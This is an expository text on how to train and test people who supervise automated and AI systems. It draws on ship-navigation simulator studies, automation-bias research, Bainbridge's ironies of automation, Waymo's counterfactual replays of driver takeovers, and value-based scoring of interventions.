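# Training and testing people who supervise AI systems: simulation, practice and records of intervention

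## What supervising an AI system involves and how it goes wrong

Human supervision of an AI system means that a person watches what the system decides and has the power to overrule it. Policy writers often call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop". Deck officers supervise ships that plan their own way around other traffic, control-room staff supervise automated chemical plants, radiologists check the findings of image-reading software, drivers watch over cars that steer themselves, and programmers review the work of software agents. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

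Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that measure, assigning someone to watch a system achieves little unless that person catches its mistakes. Tests can examine how well people do this and whether they can learn to do it better, once the task and its failures have been identified.

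The supervisor is the person who watches the system and can overrule it. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops, changes or replaces what the system would have done. It is necessary if the outcome without it would have been unacceptable by some stated standard, and unnecessary otherwise. A miss is a failure to make a necessary intervention in time.

### The steps of the task

Norwegian researchers have built a simulator test in which a navigator supervises a ship that steers itself. Another ship is crossing from the right, and the international collision regulations require the navigator's ship to give way. The system alerts her, and the electronic chart shows the original route and, beside it, a dotted line for the turn that the system proposes. The ship will begin the turn in a minute or two unless she takes over.

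The supervisor has to notice when something needs her attention, and the alert helps only if the system recognises that the situation is difficult. She has to understand which ships are near, where they are heading and which must give way. She also has to understand the system's plan, including which ships it takes into account and what the turn is for. Then she has to judge whether the plan is acceptable, which it can be even if she would have chosen a different one. If it is not acceptable, she has to take control early enough for her own manoeuvre to work.

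Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop for AI systems in general, in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors again to see what the intervention did. Understanding the system's plan should be a separate step, because a person can read the traffic correctly and still misunderstand the plan. For example, the collision-avoidance planner in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate course on seven criteria, including collision risk, compliance with the collision regulations and departure from the set speed and heading, and selects the course with the lowest total penalty. The navigator sees the selected course as a line on a chart, but not the scores behind it.

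Jose and colleagues tried to make a ship-navigation system's reasoning visible by showing its proposed course beside an alternative, along with the consideration on which the proposed course gained most. Four experienced officers tested this on recorded encounters that they could pause and rewind. They found it helpful for understanding the system's reasoning but were less sure that it gave them enough to accept or decline a plan. In the simplest encounter, one officer hardly looked at the explanations because the drawn course was clear enough. In an encounter with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four declined the plan because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a course that departed from the regulations. No explanation of how the planner weighed its options could have settled that, so understanding a plan and judging it are separate steps. With only four participants,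 the study illustrates this problem but does not measure it.

The planner's explanations were at least based on the same costs it used to choose the course, but a language model's account of its own work may not reflect how it did that work. *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth's commentary on the psychology of the role, warns that fluent and suitably hedged explanations can give the supervisor the impression that the system is already checking itself, and so encourage the supervisor to relax.

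The last step, acting in time, depends heavily on circumstances. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised simulated ships. They performed worse with 20 seconds to respond than with 60, and with three ships to watch than with one.

### Approving a decision and watching a running system

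In the study by Jose and colleagues, the officer approves the manoeuvre before the ship carries it out. A software agent that asks permission before it runs each command works the same way. In both cases, the proposed action doesn't go ahead unless the supervisor approves it. Someone supervising a system that is already running, such as the driver of a car that steers itself, has a different job, because the system carries on unless they step in. The navigator with a minute or two to decide is in between, because she sees the plan in advance but it goes ahead unless she objects.

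A supervisor who watches a running system has to notice more than one who approves its proposals. Veitch and colleagues distinguish a handover, in which the automation detects a critical event and passes control to the person, from a takeover, in which the person has to detect the event. Approving proposals requires much less noticing, but the supervisor has to judge every proposal, and they may come faster than anyone can examine them. Hallsworth describes both problems in office work, where supervisors can lose attention because they have too little to do or tire because they have too much to verify, and says the same person may experience both on the same day.

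### Trust, reliance and error

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the observable act of following the system. A driver who is confident that her satellite navigation will get her to the airport trusts it, and she relies on it when she turns left on its instruction. Either can occur without the other. A driver lost in a strange city may follow a device she doubts, and a driver who trusts the device may leave it off because entering the address is too much trouble.

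Over-trust is more confidence in a system than its performance on the case at hand warrants. A system can deserve confidence in general but none in a particular kind of situation. For example, a driver over-trusts a navigation device if he believes it about a road that closed last month because it has been right on every motorway. Lee and See call the opposite failing distrust, in which confidence falls short of what the system can do. They cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In a supervisor, distrust leads to unnecessary interventions.

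Complacency means checking a system less than one should, given its known fallibility. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the carmaker's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote afterwards that he had driven past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. His experience fits the findings of a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners.

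Automation bias is the use of a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Someone who proofreads a letter by looking only at the words that the spelling checker has underlined shows it. The bias leads to two kinds of error:

- An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. The writer leaves "form" where "from" should be, because nothing underlined it.
- A commission error is acting on a system recommendation that is wrong. The writer accepts a suggested correction that turns a colleague's surname into a vegetable.

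The ship's navigator commits an omission error if she overlooks a small boat that the system failed to detect, and a commission error if she approves a turn towards a vessel clearly visible on her radar. Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" more broadly to mean any tendency to over-rely on a system. The narrower sense is more useful for testing because an examiner can observe whether a person consulted other evidence.

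Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that gives an idea of how common these errors can be. Eighty students worked through simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to waypoints on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenter told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid made recommendations that contradicted the instruments, and students followed them an average of 3.92 times.

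The aid still helped overall, with students who had it responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. The students who followed it underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. If over-trust were the whole explanation, people who underrated the aid should have checked it more. They followed it anyway, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what supervisors do.

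### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that making a system more reliable can make its supervisor's job harder.

Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to the supervisor, whom Bainbridge calls the operator. The operator also has to monitor the automated parts. Because the machine now does the routine work, the operator stops practising it. Physical skills decay without use, particularly their finer timing. An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After years of monitoring, an expert can end up performing like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. They acquire it only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge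 reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills from earlier years of manual control, which later generations would never have the chance to build.

The cases that still need a person are the abnormal ones. Something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, so the operator needs more skill than average, but lack of practice has left her with less. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in at once has no time for this.

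Watching an automated system is also hard for an unskilled person. Bainbridge, drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. The computer is used because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

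Some parts of Bainbridge's argument are better supported than others. Researchers have since measured the loss of unused skill. Her half-hour limit looks less firm, since Veitch and colleagues compared five minutes of passive monitoring with thirty and found an effect on boredom but only minor effects on performance. However, thirty minutes hardly goes beyond her limit, so the study is weak evidence about a whole night watch. An alert like the navigator's also removes much of the need for vigilance, but it doesn't help with rusty ship-handling, and the navigator may make omission errors whenever it fails to sound.

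Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She opposed making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her objection is relevant to planted errors, which are AI mistakes that someone deliberately puts into an exercise or live work to see whether the supervisor catches them. The objection is stronger for live work, because the supervisor must keep using the same system afterwards.

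### Why skill at the task is not enough

Supervising a ship that navigates itself requires knowing the collision regulations, without which nobody can judge a turn, but it also requires skills that a good navigator may not have. A navigator at the helm knows her own intentions and builds up her picture of the traffic as she acts on it, whereas a supervisor has to take in the traffic at short notice and work out what the ship's planning software is doing. Many encounters allow several safe manoeuvres, so a navigator who overrules every plan that differs from her own will supervise badly, even if she steers well. She also needs to know where the particular system tends to fail, which ordinary navigation will not teach her.

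The ship study by Veitch and colleagues fits this account. It compared navigators with video-game players and found that both groups brought useful skills and neither did better. With only 32 participants spread over five experimental factors, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the navigators, so it does not show that seamanship is irrelevant. Skitka's experiment is better evidence. Students without the aid caught nearly all of the six critical events, so the events were well within such students' ability. Others from the same pool missed two or three events when they had the aid to rely on, though they too would have passed a test of the unaided task.

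### What training can supply

According to Gaube and colleagues, a person needs authority, relevant skills, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation in order to intervene. If several people share the duty, they must also coordinate. The intervention must be feasible with the time and means available.

Training supplies skill most directly. For the navigator, this includes recognising a bad plan and handling the ship after a sudden takeover. Training can also supply part of her awareness of the situation by teaching her where to look and what cues mean, but it cannot make up for information missing from the display. Willingness is harder to teach. Practice may make her readier to act, but Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a course does not change those targets. Only the employer can grant authority,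 and a navigator's skill in recognising bad manoeuvres is of no use if she lacks permission to take the helm. People need a clear division of duties before they can rehearse coordination. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

Even the claim that training improves skill and awareness needs evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training that made these errors rarer without preventing them entirely would still be worth having.

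## How a simulator test of supervision works

To find out whether training makes these errors rarer, an examiner has to count them. That is hard on a working ship, where no two encounters are alike and nobody would let a bad plan run just to see whether the officer stops it. In a simulator, the examiner can choose the encounters, decide beforehand which of the system's plans will be poor, and show everyone the same plans. The Norwegian test in which a navigator judges a dotted line on a chart works this way.

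### One run of the test

Seven second-year deck officers took the test. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) appears to describe the same sessions, and lists the participants as final-year deck officer students with at least two years at sea. The researchers told the officers that they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operation centre, a control room on shore. They knew where the ships were but could not follow each one closely. If a ship's navigation system met a situation that a person needed to check, it would raise a red flag and the officer would go to that ship's bridge.

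The bridge was a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a real bridge with working instruments and a view of the sea. It had radar, an autopilot, throttle and rudder controls, and two electronic charts, one of which showed the system's proposal. The officer's ship was an 80-metre container vessel in Storfjorden, a fjord three to four nautical miles wide where coastal ferries cross every half hour. She learned when the manoeuvre would start, between one and two minutes after the alert. The autopilot then followed the proposed line unless she took the controls.

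In one encounter, a ferry was approaching from the right, and the officer's ship had to give way to it. Another ship was approaching from the left and had to give way to hers, while a third posed no risk. The system proposed to pass behind the ferry, as the collision regulations require, so the correct response was not to intervene. In other encounters, the other ship had to give way, so the system proposed to hold course and speed, and the officer had to judge that plan.

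Each officer went through eight encounters in random order, for 56 runs in all. Random order matters because people learn as they go. If everyone had met the hardest encounter first, poor performance on it could have been due to its difficulty or to the officers being new to the test. The researchers timed the interventions, interviewed the officers afterwards about their reasons, and compared each decision with a reference answer, an independent expert verdict on whether the encounter called for an intervention.

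The length of the decision window is a compromise. An earlier alert would give the officer more time, but the system would have to predict the traffic further ahead, so it would raise more false alarms and miss more real problems. The window is very short for someone who arrives knowing nothing about the situation, and far shorter than the time Bainbridge's process operators allowed themselves before a shift.

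### Why supervision is easier to compare than sailing

An examiner who tests ordinary ship-handling can start every candidate from the same position, but if one slows down and another turns early, they will be dealing with different traffic within a few minutes. The examiner then has to compare candidates who faced different problems. The international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) is little help, because it lacks detail on the skills that safe navigation requires and on how to assess them.

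A ship that steers itself follows the same path in every run until somebody intervenes, so all seven officers saw the same ships in the same places and judged the same proposed route. The examiner could ask each of them whether this plan needed stopping and compare the answers directly.

The comparison holds only until an officer intervenes. After that, each officer is steering the ship herself, so their situations differ again. Timing also makes the decisions to intervene harder to compare, because an officer who takes over after 90 seconds has seen more of the same encounter, and so has more evidence, than one who takes over after 15.

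Repeatable encounters also let researchers compare displays. They can run the same encounter with a plain chart and with one that marks the ships the system has taken into account, and see which leads to better decisions. The Storfjorden researchers proposed this for future work, including some encounters in which the system has failed to detect a ship. An officer could see from the marked chart that the system had missed a vessel, but with the plain chart she would have to work it out from the shape of the route.

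### Choosing the encounters and scripting the AI

The researchers picked the eight encounters from 1,010 real ferry crossings because they were challenging. In several, the ships had departed from the collision regulations. Using real traffic keeps a test from consisting only of textbook crossings. However, results from hard cases describe an officer's judgement at difficult moments, and most of a voyage is much easier.

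In four of the eight, the system's proposal contained a mild, planted error. According to Madsen and colleagues, none of these proposals would have led to a collision, but better solutions were available.

A system that gets half of its proposals wrong is presumably far worse than any that a shipping company would accept, but the test could hardly work otherwise. If one proposal in a hundred were poor, an officer would need about 400 runs to meet four bad ones, which would take more than 33 hours at five minutes a run. However, an officer who has just caught two bad plans is likely to look harder at the next. The results are therefore evidence about judgement after an alert, and much less about staying watchful for months over a system that is nearly always right. Because every run began with an alert, they provide no evidence about what happens when one fails to sound.

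An experienced navigator, not an AI, worked out each proposal in advance, and the researchers entered it as a series of waypoints for the autopilot to follow. The participants did not know this. Scripting the system lets the examiner choose the errors and present the same ones to everyone. It also avoids a technical problem. Simulator scenery looks real enough to a navigator, but software that detects ships in camera images may not respond to it as it would to the real sea. *Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks* (2021) proposes using a neural network to convert the simulator's images into a form suited to the detection software, then feeding the results back into the simulation.

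A script contains only the mistakes its author thought of. A real planner may fail in ways that an experienced navigator would not think of, and a supervisor most needs to recognise those failures. Jose and colleagues used a working planner that recalculated its course every five seconds, but they gave it perfect knowledge of the other ships' positions and made those ships travel in straight lines. That setup could expose bad planning but not failures of detection. An examiner could get some of the benefits of both a script and a working planner by recording a real system's mistakes and replaying them.

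### What the officers did

The officers supervised well in simple traffic. When a single ship is crossing from the right and the system proposes a turn to the right, an officer can easily tell that the system has detected the ship, determined that it must give way, and is about to do so. A proposed change of speed would be just as easy to interpret.

The participants' decisions got worse as the traffic became more complex. Five of the seven told Madsen and colleagues that the system's reasoning was much harder to follow when it had to account for more than one ship. Almost all of them brought up the same encounter, in which two ships were approaching from the right. They thought the proposed line meant turning left and crossing ahead of both, which a ship that has to give way is supposed to avoid under the regulations. In fact the ship would have passed behind the first and only then turned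 left, to leave more room for the second. A line on a chart shows where the ship will go, but not where the other ships will be when it gets there. All seven asked for a way to run the situation forward and see how the manoeuvre would turn out.

The officers also differed widely in how readily they intervened. Given the same eight plans, one took over in seven encounters and another in only two. The researchers suggested that some officers may have mistrusted the system while others relied on it too much. That is plausible, but a count of interventions is not enough to establish it. An officer might take over often because she is more comfortable steering, or because she assumes an examiner wants to see her act. One who rarely takes over might have examined every plan carefully and set a low standard for what was acceptable.

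Many interventions came early. The quickest came 15 seconds after the alert, when the officer still had at least three-quarters of her time left. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that a takeover can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The two figures may not cover the same interval, since one study may measure until the person touches the controls and another until she has control of the vessel. Even so, 15 seconds is very little time to read a radar, a chart and a proposed route.

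Some of the officers who intervened had no objection to the plan. Several who took over when they did not need to said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible. Two participants similarly told Madsen and colleagues that the system should start its manoeuvres sooner. Wanting to turn early is reasonable, because an early turn shows the other ship the navigator's intentions. However, the results do not distinguish an officer who agreed with the system but was impatient from one who wrongly rejected a sound plan. The researchers suggested letting the supervisor approve a manoeuvre so that the ship can begin it immediately.

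With seven people and eight encounters, these findings are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. The 56 runs also provide less evidence than 56 independent runs would, because each officer's habits affected all eight of her decisions. The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* includes a larger controlled experiment, with 34 navigators. The Storfjorden participants were used to simulators but had never worked with this system, so the results describe only first use. After a month with it, they might have learned to read the dotted line better or stopped looking at it closely.

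### Changing the conditions

The Storfjorden test varied the traffic and kept the officer's working conditions much the same. Veitch and colleagues varied the working conditions by changing five factors, each with two settings. Each of their 32 participants went through a handover and then a takeover.

| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skillset | Video-game players or navigators | Neither group did better overall |
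| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | Available or unavailable | Worse without it |

This is a factorial experiment, meaning that the researchers combined the settings instead of testing one factor at a time. Five factors with two settings each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. This design needs fewer people because each person's result counts towards several comparisons, such as 20 seconds with 60 and one ship with three. Five separate experiments of the same size would need 160 people.

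The comparisons are still small, with 16 people in each group if the participants divide evenly. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a comparison of that size has a little under a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, and only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference half as large. The drops in performance with more ships, less time and no decision support are more informative than the finding of no difference between gamers and navigators, because an effect has to be fairly large to show up in such a small sample. But small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

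Two features of the design limit what it can show. Researchers can randomly assign people to 20 or 60 seconds but not to being a navigator, so the navigators and non-navigators may have differed in age or experience with screens as well as in seamanship. The handover also always came before the takeover, so any difference in how people performed at the takeover might come from the lack of an alert or from having just practised.

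A short time limit makes a failure harder to interpret. If taking control of a vessel requires more than 20 seconds, someone who fails within a 20-second window may still have judged the situation well. To test judgement, an examiner should first measure how long a competent person needs to take control, then set a window that also leaves time to think. A shorter window is useful for finding out whether the job is feasible at all.

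The number of ships matters because shipping companies would save little by paying one person on shore to watch each ship. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a "six-ships concept", in which one person supervises up to six vessels in open water with little traffic and spends about ten minutes of every hour on each. Each ship would go without close attention for about 50 minutes at a time, and the supervisor would depend on alerts in between. According to the same review, it is hard to monitor even one uncrewed vessel with current displays. The Storfjorden officers were told that they had eight ships in their charge, but they handled one encounter at a time, and no second red flag went up while they were deciding. A test for someone who will supervise several ships should include two alerts that overlap.

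People did better with decision support than without it, as Skitka's students did with their automated aid. That comparison does not show how they would respond to support that is wrong. The four poor proposals in Storfjorden were meant to test that.

### What to record

For each run, the examiner should record the supervisor's decision, its time, the information the supervisor consulted, the reason the supervisor gave and the outcome. With only a count of interventions, the examiner cannot tell whether a supervisor who intervened was impatient or mistaken, or whether an approval was careful or a lucky guess.

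The supervisor's decision needs more than two categories. She may intervene to reject the plan or merely to start it sooner, and the course and speed she chose will often show which. If she does not intervene, she may have approved the plan or may still have been deciding when the ship began to turn. A button marked "plan accepted" would separate these last two cases and record when she approved each plan. The button should only write to the log. If the ship waited for her to press it, she would be approving proposals instead of watching a running system.

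The clock should start at the alert. The record should also include when the manoeuvre was due to begin and the last moment when taking over could still have worked, since a correct decision that comes too late is a miss. Times mean little if the person can stop the clock, as the officers could in the study by Jose and colleagues.

A record of what the supervisor consulted is the most direct evidence of automation bias. Suppose two officers accept a sound plan after 30 seconds. One checked the radar and looked out of the window, while the other only glanced at the dotted line. Both are right, but only the first could have noticed if the plan had been wrong. An eye tracker can record where each officer looked, and the simulator can log any changes they made to the radar or chart display.

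A person can look at a radar without understanding it. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, measured understanding directly with the situation awareness global assessment technique. In its standard form, the examiner freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks what is happening and what will happen next. The participants, nautical students and licensed navigators, preferred the displays that helped them foresee how a situation would develop. But the added displays did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A change of display may alter how readily people intervene, so the log should state which display the supervisor had. Since a freeze interrupts the task and gives the person time to think, the examiner should time decisions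 in separate runs without freezes.

A supervisor can make the right decision for the wrong reason. In the encounter with two ships from the right, the proposal was poor, but an officer who overruled it because she mistakenly thought it would cross ahead of both ships might well reject a good plan that looked similar. The examiner should ask for the reason straight after each run. By the end of eight encounters people may confuse one with another, and anyone who has seen how a run ended may adjust her account to fit the outcome.

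Finally, the simulation should keep running after the decision, and the log should include the closest distance to any other ship. In one crowded Storfjorden encounter, two officers who intervened unnecessarily brought their ship into a close-quarters situation without realising it. The examiner can also run the same encounter with nobody on the bridge and compare the distances to see whether the intervention made the ship safer. A single good outcome can be luck, so the distance should supplement the reference answer rather than replace it.

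## Deciding whether an intervention was necessary

Every score in a supervision test depends on the examiner's reference answer about whether an intervention was necessary. If that answer is wrong, a supervisor loses marks for a good decision. To set the answer, the examiner has to work out what would have happened if the supervisor had done nothing, then decide whether that outcome would have been acceptable.

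An intervention was necessary if leaving the system in control would have led to an outcome that a stated standard rules out. Judging this means accounting for everything the system would have done next, including correcting itself. A car drifting towards the kerb may be about to steer back, so an examiner who always assumes that a car will stay on its present path will count too many interventions as necessary.

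A standard for judging whether an intervention was necessary has to specify the harm it was meant to prevent. For years, California made companies testing self-driving cars report takeovers required for "the safe operation of the vehicle". Critics thought this wording let companies withhold events, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. The California DMV also complained that routine takeovers were overreported. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* gives this as one reason for replacing these reports with reports on safety-relevant and safety-critical takeovers.

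A precise standard also separates necessary interventions from those that merely help. Suppose a system would pass another ship at 600 metres, and the supervisor takes over and passes at 900. Her intervention was necessary if the standard requires 800 metres, but helpful and unnecessary if it requires 500, because the system's plan already met it.

None of the four planted errors in the Storfjorden test would have caused a collision. If an intervention is necessary only when it prevents a collision, no officer made a necessary intervention in any of the 56 runs. The experts must have applied a stricter standard. The researchers warned that a small change of course or speed may be helpful but not really necessary. With a written standard, such as a minimum passing distance together with the duty to give way, the officers and the experts would know which interventions count as necessary.

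A necessary intervention must also come in time, and even a fraction of a second can matter. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a test of driving software in which an expert took control when a hazard became critical. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the road user who posed the hazard from 11.1% to 28.0%, while taking over earlier brought no clear improvement. An examiner can find the deadline for an encounter the same way, by varying the time of the takeover and seeing when the outcome gets worse.

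The definition so far depends on what would have happened without the intervention, which the supervisor cannot know when she decides. An intervention is justified if a competent person with the same displays and the same time would have judged the risk unacceptable. A justified intervention can still turn out to have been unnecessary. An intervention can also be necessary but unjustified, as when someone takes over on a whim just before the system would have failed. We should judge the system with hindsight, but to judge the supervisor fairly we have to consider what she could have known.

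### Asking independent experts

The Storfjorden researchers had three experts independently assess the encounters. Their method called for giving the experts all the relevant information, letting them replay each encounter, and excluding any encounter on which they disagreed.

Experts can weigh things that no formula captures well. The collision regulations leave room for judgement, and an experienced navigator knows when a manoeuvre that complies with them will still alarm the other ship's crew. A panel of experts also works where no simulator is good enough to predict the outcome. Independent judgements matter because experts who discuss a case before judging it may follow the most senior among them.

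Dropping the disputed encounters leaves only those with an agreed answer, but it removes many of the hardest cases. Suppose three experts judge each encounter independently. If each has a 95% chance of favouring a particular verdict on an easy encounter, all three will agree about 86% of the time. If that chance falls to 70% on a hard encounter, they will agree only 37% of the time. An examiner who starts with 50 easy and 50 hard encounters will keep about 43 easy and 18 or 19 hard ones. The hard cases fall from half of the test to 30%, so a supervisor's score on the remaining test will overstate how well she handles the full range.

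Experts can also agree by chance. If each of three experts is equally likely to judge an intervention necessary or unnecessary, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and the examiner will treat an uncertain case as settled. A larger panel makes this less likely, but its members will also disagree more often, so the examiner will discard more encounters. It would be better to keep the disputed encounters, report results on them separately, and compare the supervisor's reasons with those of the experts on each side.

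An expert who has watched the replay of an encounter to the end knows which ship turned and which held its course, and will find it hard to set that knowledge aside. Using two panels would avoid this. One would see the whole encounter and decide whether an intervention was necessary, while the other would see only what was on the bridge during the decision window and decide whether one was justified.

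### Replaying events without the supervisor

An examiner using a simulator can easily replay an encounter with nobody on the bridge, and can also design one that requires an intervention. For the driving-simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), researchers programmed a car to overtake along a path that crossed a motorcyclist's, as if it had failed to detect him. The car would hit him unless the participant acted, so the researchers didn't need a panel to decide whether an intervention was necessary.

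Events on real roads are harder, because the other people involved cannot go through them again. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, used simulation to fill the gap. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, examined what would have followed each time a test driver switched off automated driving around Phoenix in 2019. The procedure had four steps:

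1. Start a simulated car from the real car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, supply the recorded sensor data, and run the software version that the car was using at the time.
2. Check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movements with those predicted by a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
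4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from what the car hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle.

The third step is needed because the other people on the road were reacting to the test driver. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian is staying on the pavement, takes over and drives on at the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to slow. In a replay where the Waymo car slows, the recorded car behind would drive through it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the model simulates that reaction.

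The models gave each road user a single predicted response, based on a reaction time and limits on braking and steering. In one event, a car drove the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The researchers assumed its driver was too impaired or tired to react, so in the simulation the car hit the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. If they had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might have shown no collision.

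The procedure could also miss collisions, because it used the model only when the simulated car overlapped with someone's recorded position. Suppose a test driver takes over and brakes sharply, and a startled cyclist stops at the kerb. In the replay, the cyclist still stops and the simulated car passes safely, but without the takeover the cyclist might have ridden out in front of the car.

Over 6.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with another object or road user. In 27 other cases, the test driver took over and a simulation predicted contact without the takeover, for a total of 47 events. The test driver had also taken over before two of the real contacts, and the simulation predicted that the impact would otherwise have been moderately worse. The paper counts those two as simulated, so it reports 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

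The number of necessary takeovers depends on the standard. It is 29 if any contact is unacceptable, including the two takeovers that reduced the harm without preventing it. It is 13 if the standard is at least a 10% chance of injury, and five if the standard is an impact that would set off an airbag in either vehicle.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since 27 did, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers altogether. That total includes every time automated driving was switched off, and only a tiny fraction of these had anything to do with safety, so the high percentage does not show that the test drivers were overcautious. A raw count of takeovers is almost no help in judging how many were necessary.

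Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that their simulations could not establish exactly what would have happened, and suggested estimating a range of outcomes with probabilities. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) shows how much such results can depend on assumptions. It used 745,540 recorded moments in which one car followed another on an expressway, and calculated whether the rear car would hit the front car if the front car braked. The calculation assumed a reaction time and braking strengths for both cars. Across 27 combinations of these assumptions, the share of moments that looked safe on a conventional measure but ended in a calculated collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%. Lengthening the reaction time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds raised the average share from 6.1% to 38.7%. A single replay cannot show this dependence, so an examiner should repeat it under several plausible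 assumptions and treat the case as unsettled if the verdict changes.

Newer replays can use a world model, a program that learns from driving video to generate what a scene will look like next. *BirdDreams* (2026) kept the opening image, the road and the main car's path the same and changed only the random seed, which altered how the surrounding vehicles moved. One run ended in a collision and another did not. Many such runs would give the probability of a collision if the model produces collisions about as often as they would really occur.

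Some models that simulate driving produce far too few collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models on 100 scenes, starting each scene half a second before a real crash. One model generated a collision in 9 scenes and the other in 12. In the rest, the car often left the path it had been told to follow, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. The models had learned from recordings that almost always end safely, in part because drivers and safety operators step in before a conflict becomes a crash. The recordings therefore contain few examples of what happens when nobody intervenes, and an examiner who relied on such a model would wrongly classify most last-second rescues as unnecessary.

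Adding real accident videos to the training data raised the figure to 86 of the 100 scenes. The corrected model also generated a collision in 8% of safe clips from the same accident footage, but in no more than 1% of clips from an ordinary driving dataset. Even a low rate of false collisions matters when necessary interventions are rare. If 10 of 1,000 takeovers were necessary and the model performed as it did on the accident footage, it would correctly identify about nine of them and wrongly label about 79 others as necessary. At the 1% rate, it would wrongly label about 10. A collision in the replay is therefore a reason for a person to review the case, but doesn't prove that the takeover was necessary.

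Waymo has also judged its cars by a different standard, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). It compares the car with a model of a human driver whose eyes are on the road, and the company can make the comparison stricter by giving the modelled driver faster reactions. A supervision test could use a similar standard. The examiner should not count a collision as the supervisor's miss if an attentive person could not have prevented it in the time available.

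### Scoring actions by their computed value

Robotics researchers have tried to replace the expert's judgment with a numerical measure. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, such as picking up a can. They watched on a screen and could take over with a hand controller. Their 24 sessions produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

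The researchers trained a separate program, a reference policy, until it did each task well. They used it to calculate the value of any situation and of any action in that situation. The robot earned a reward only for finishing, and a later reward counted for less, so the value of a situation depended on how many steps remained. With a discount of 1% a step, for example, a situation 50 steps from the goal has a value of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, and one 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37. The number of steps remaining can also be calculated from the value. If the best action would leave 50 steps to go and the chosen action leaves 150, the chosen action scores 150/50 = 3, where 1 is perfect.

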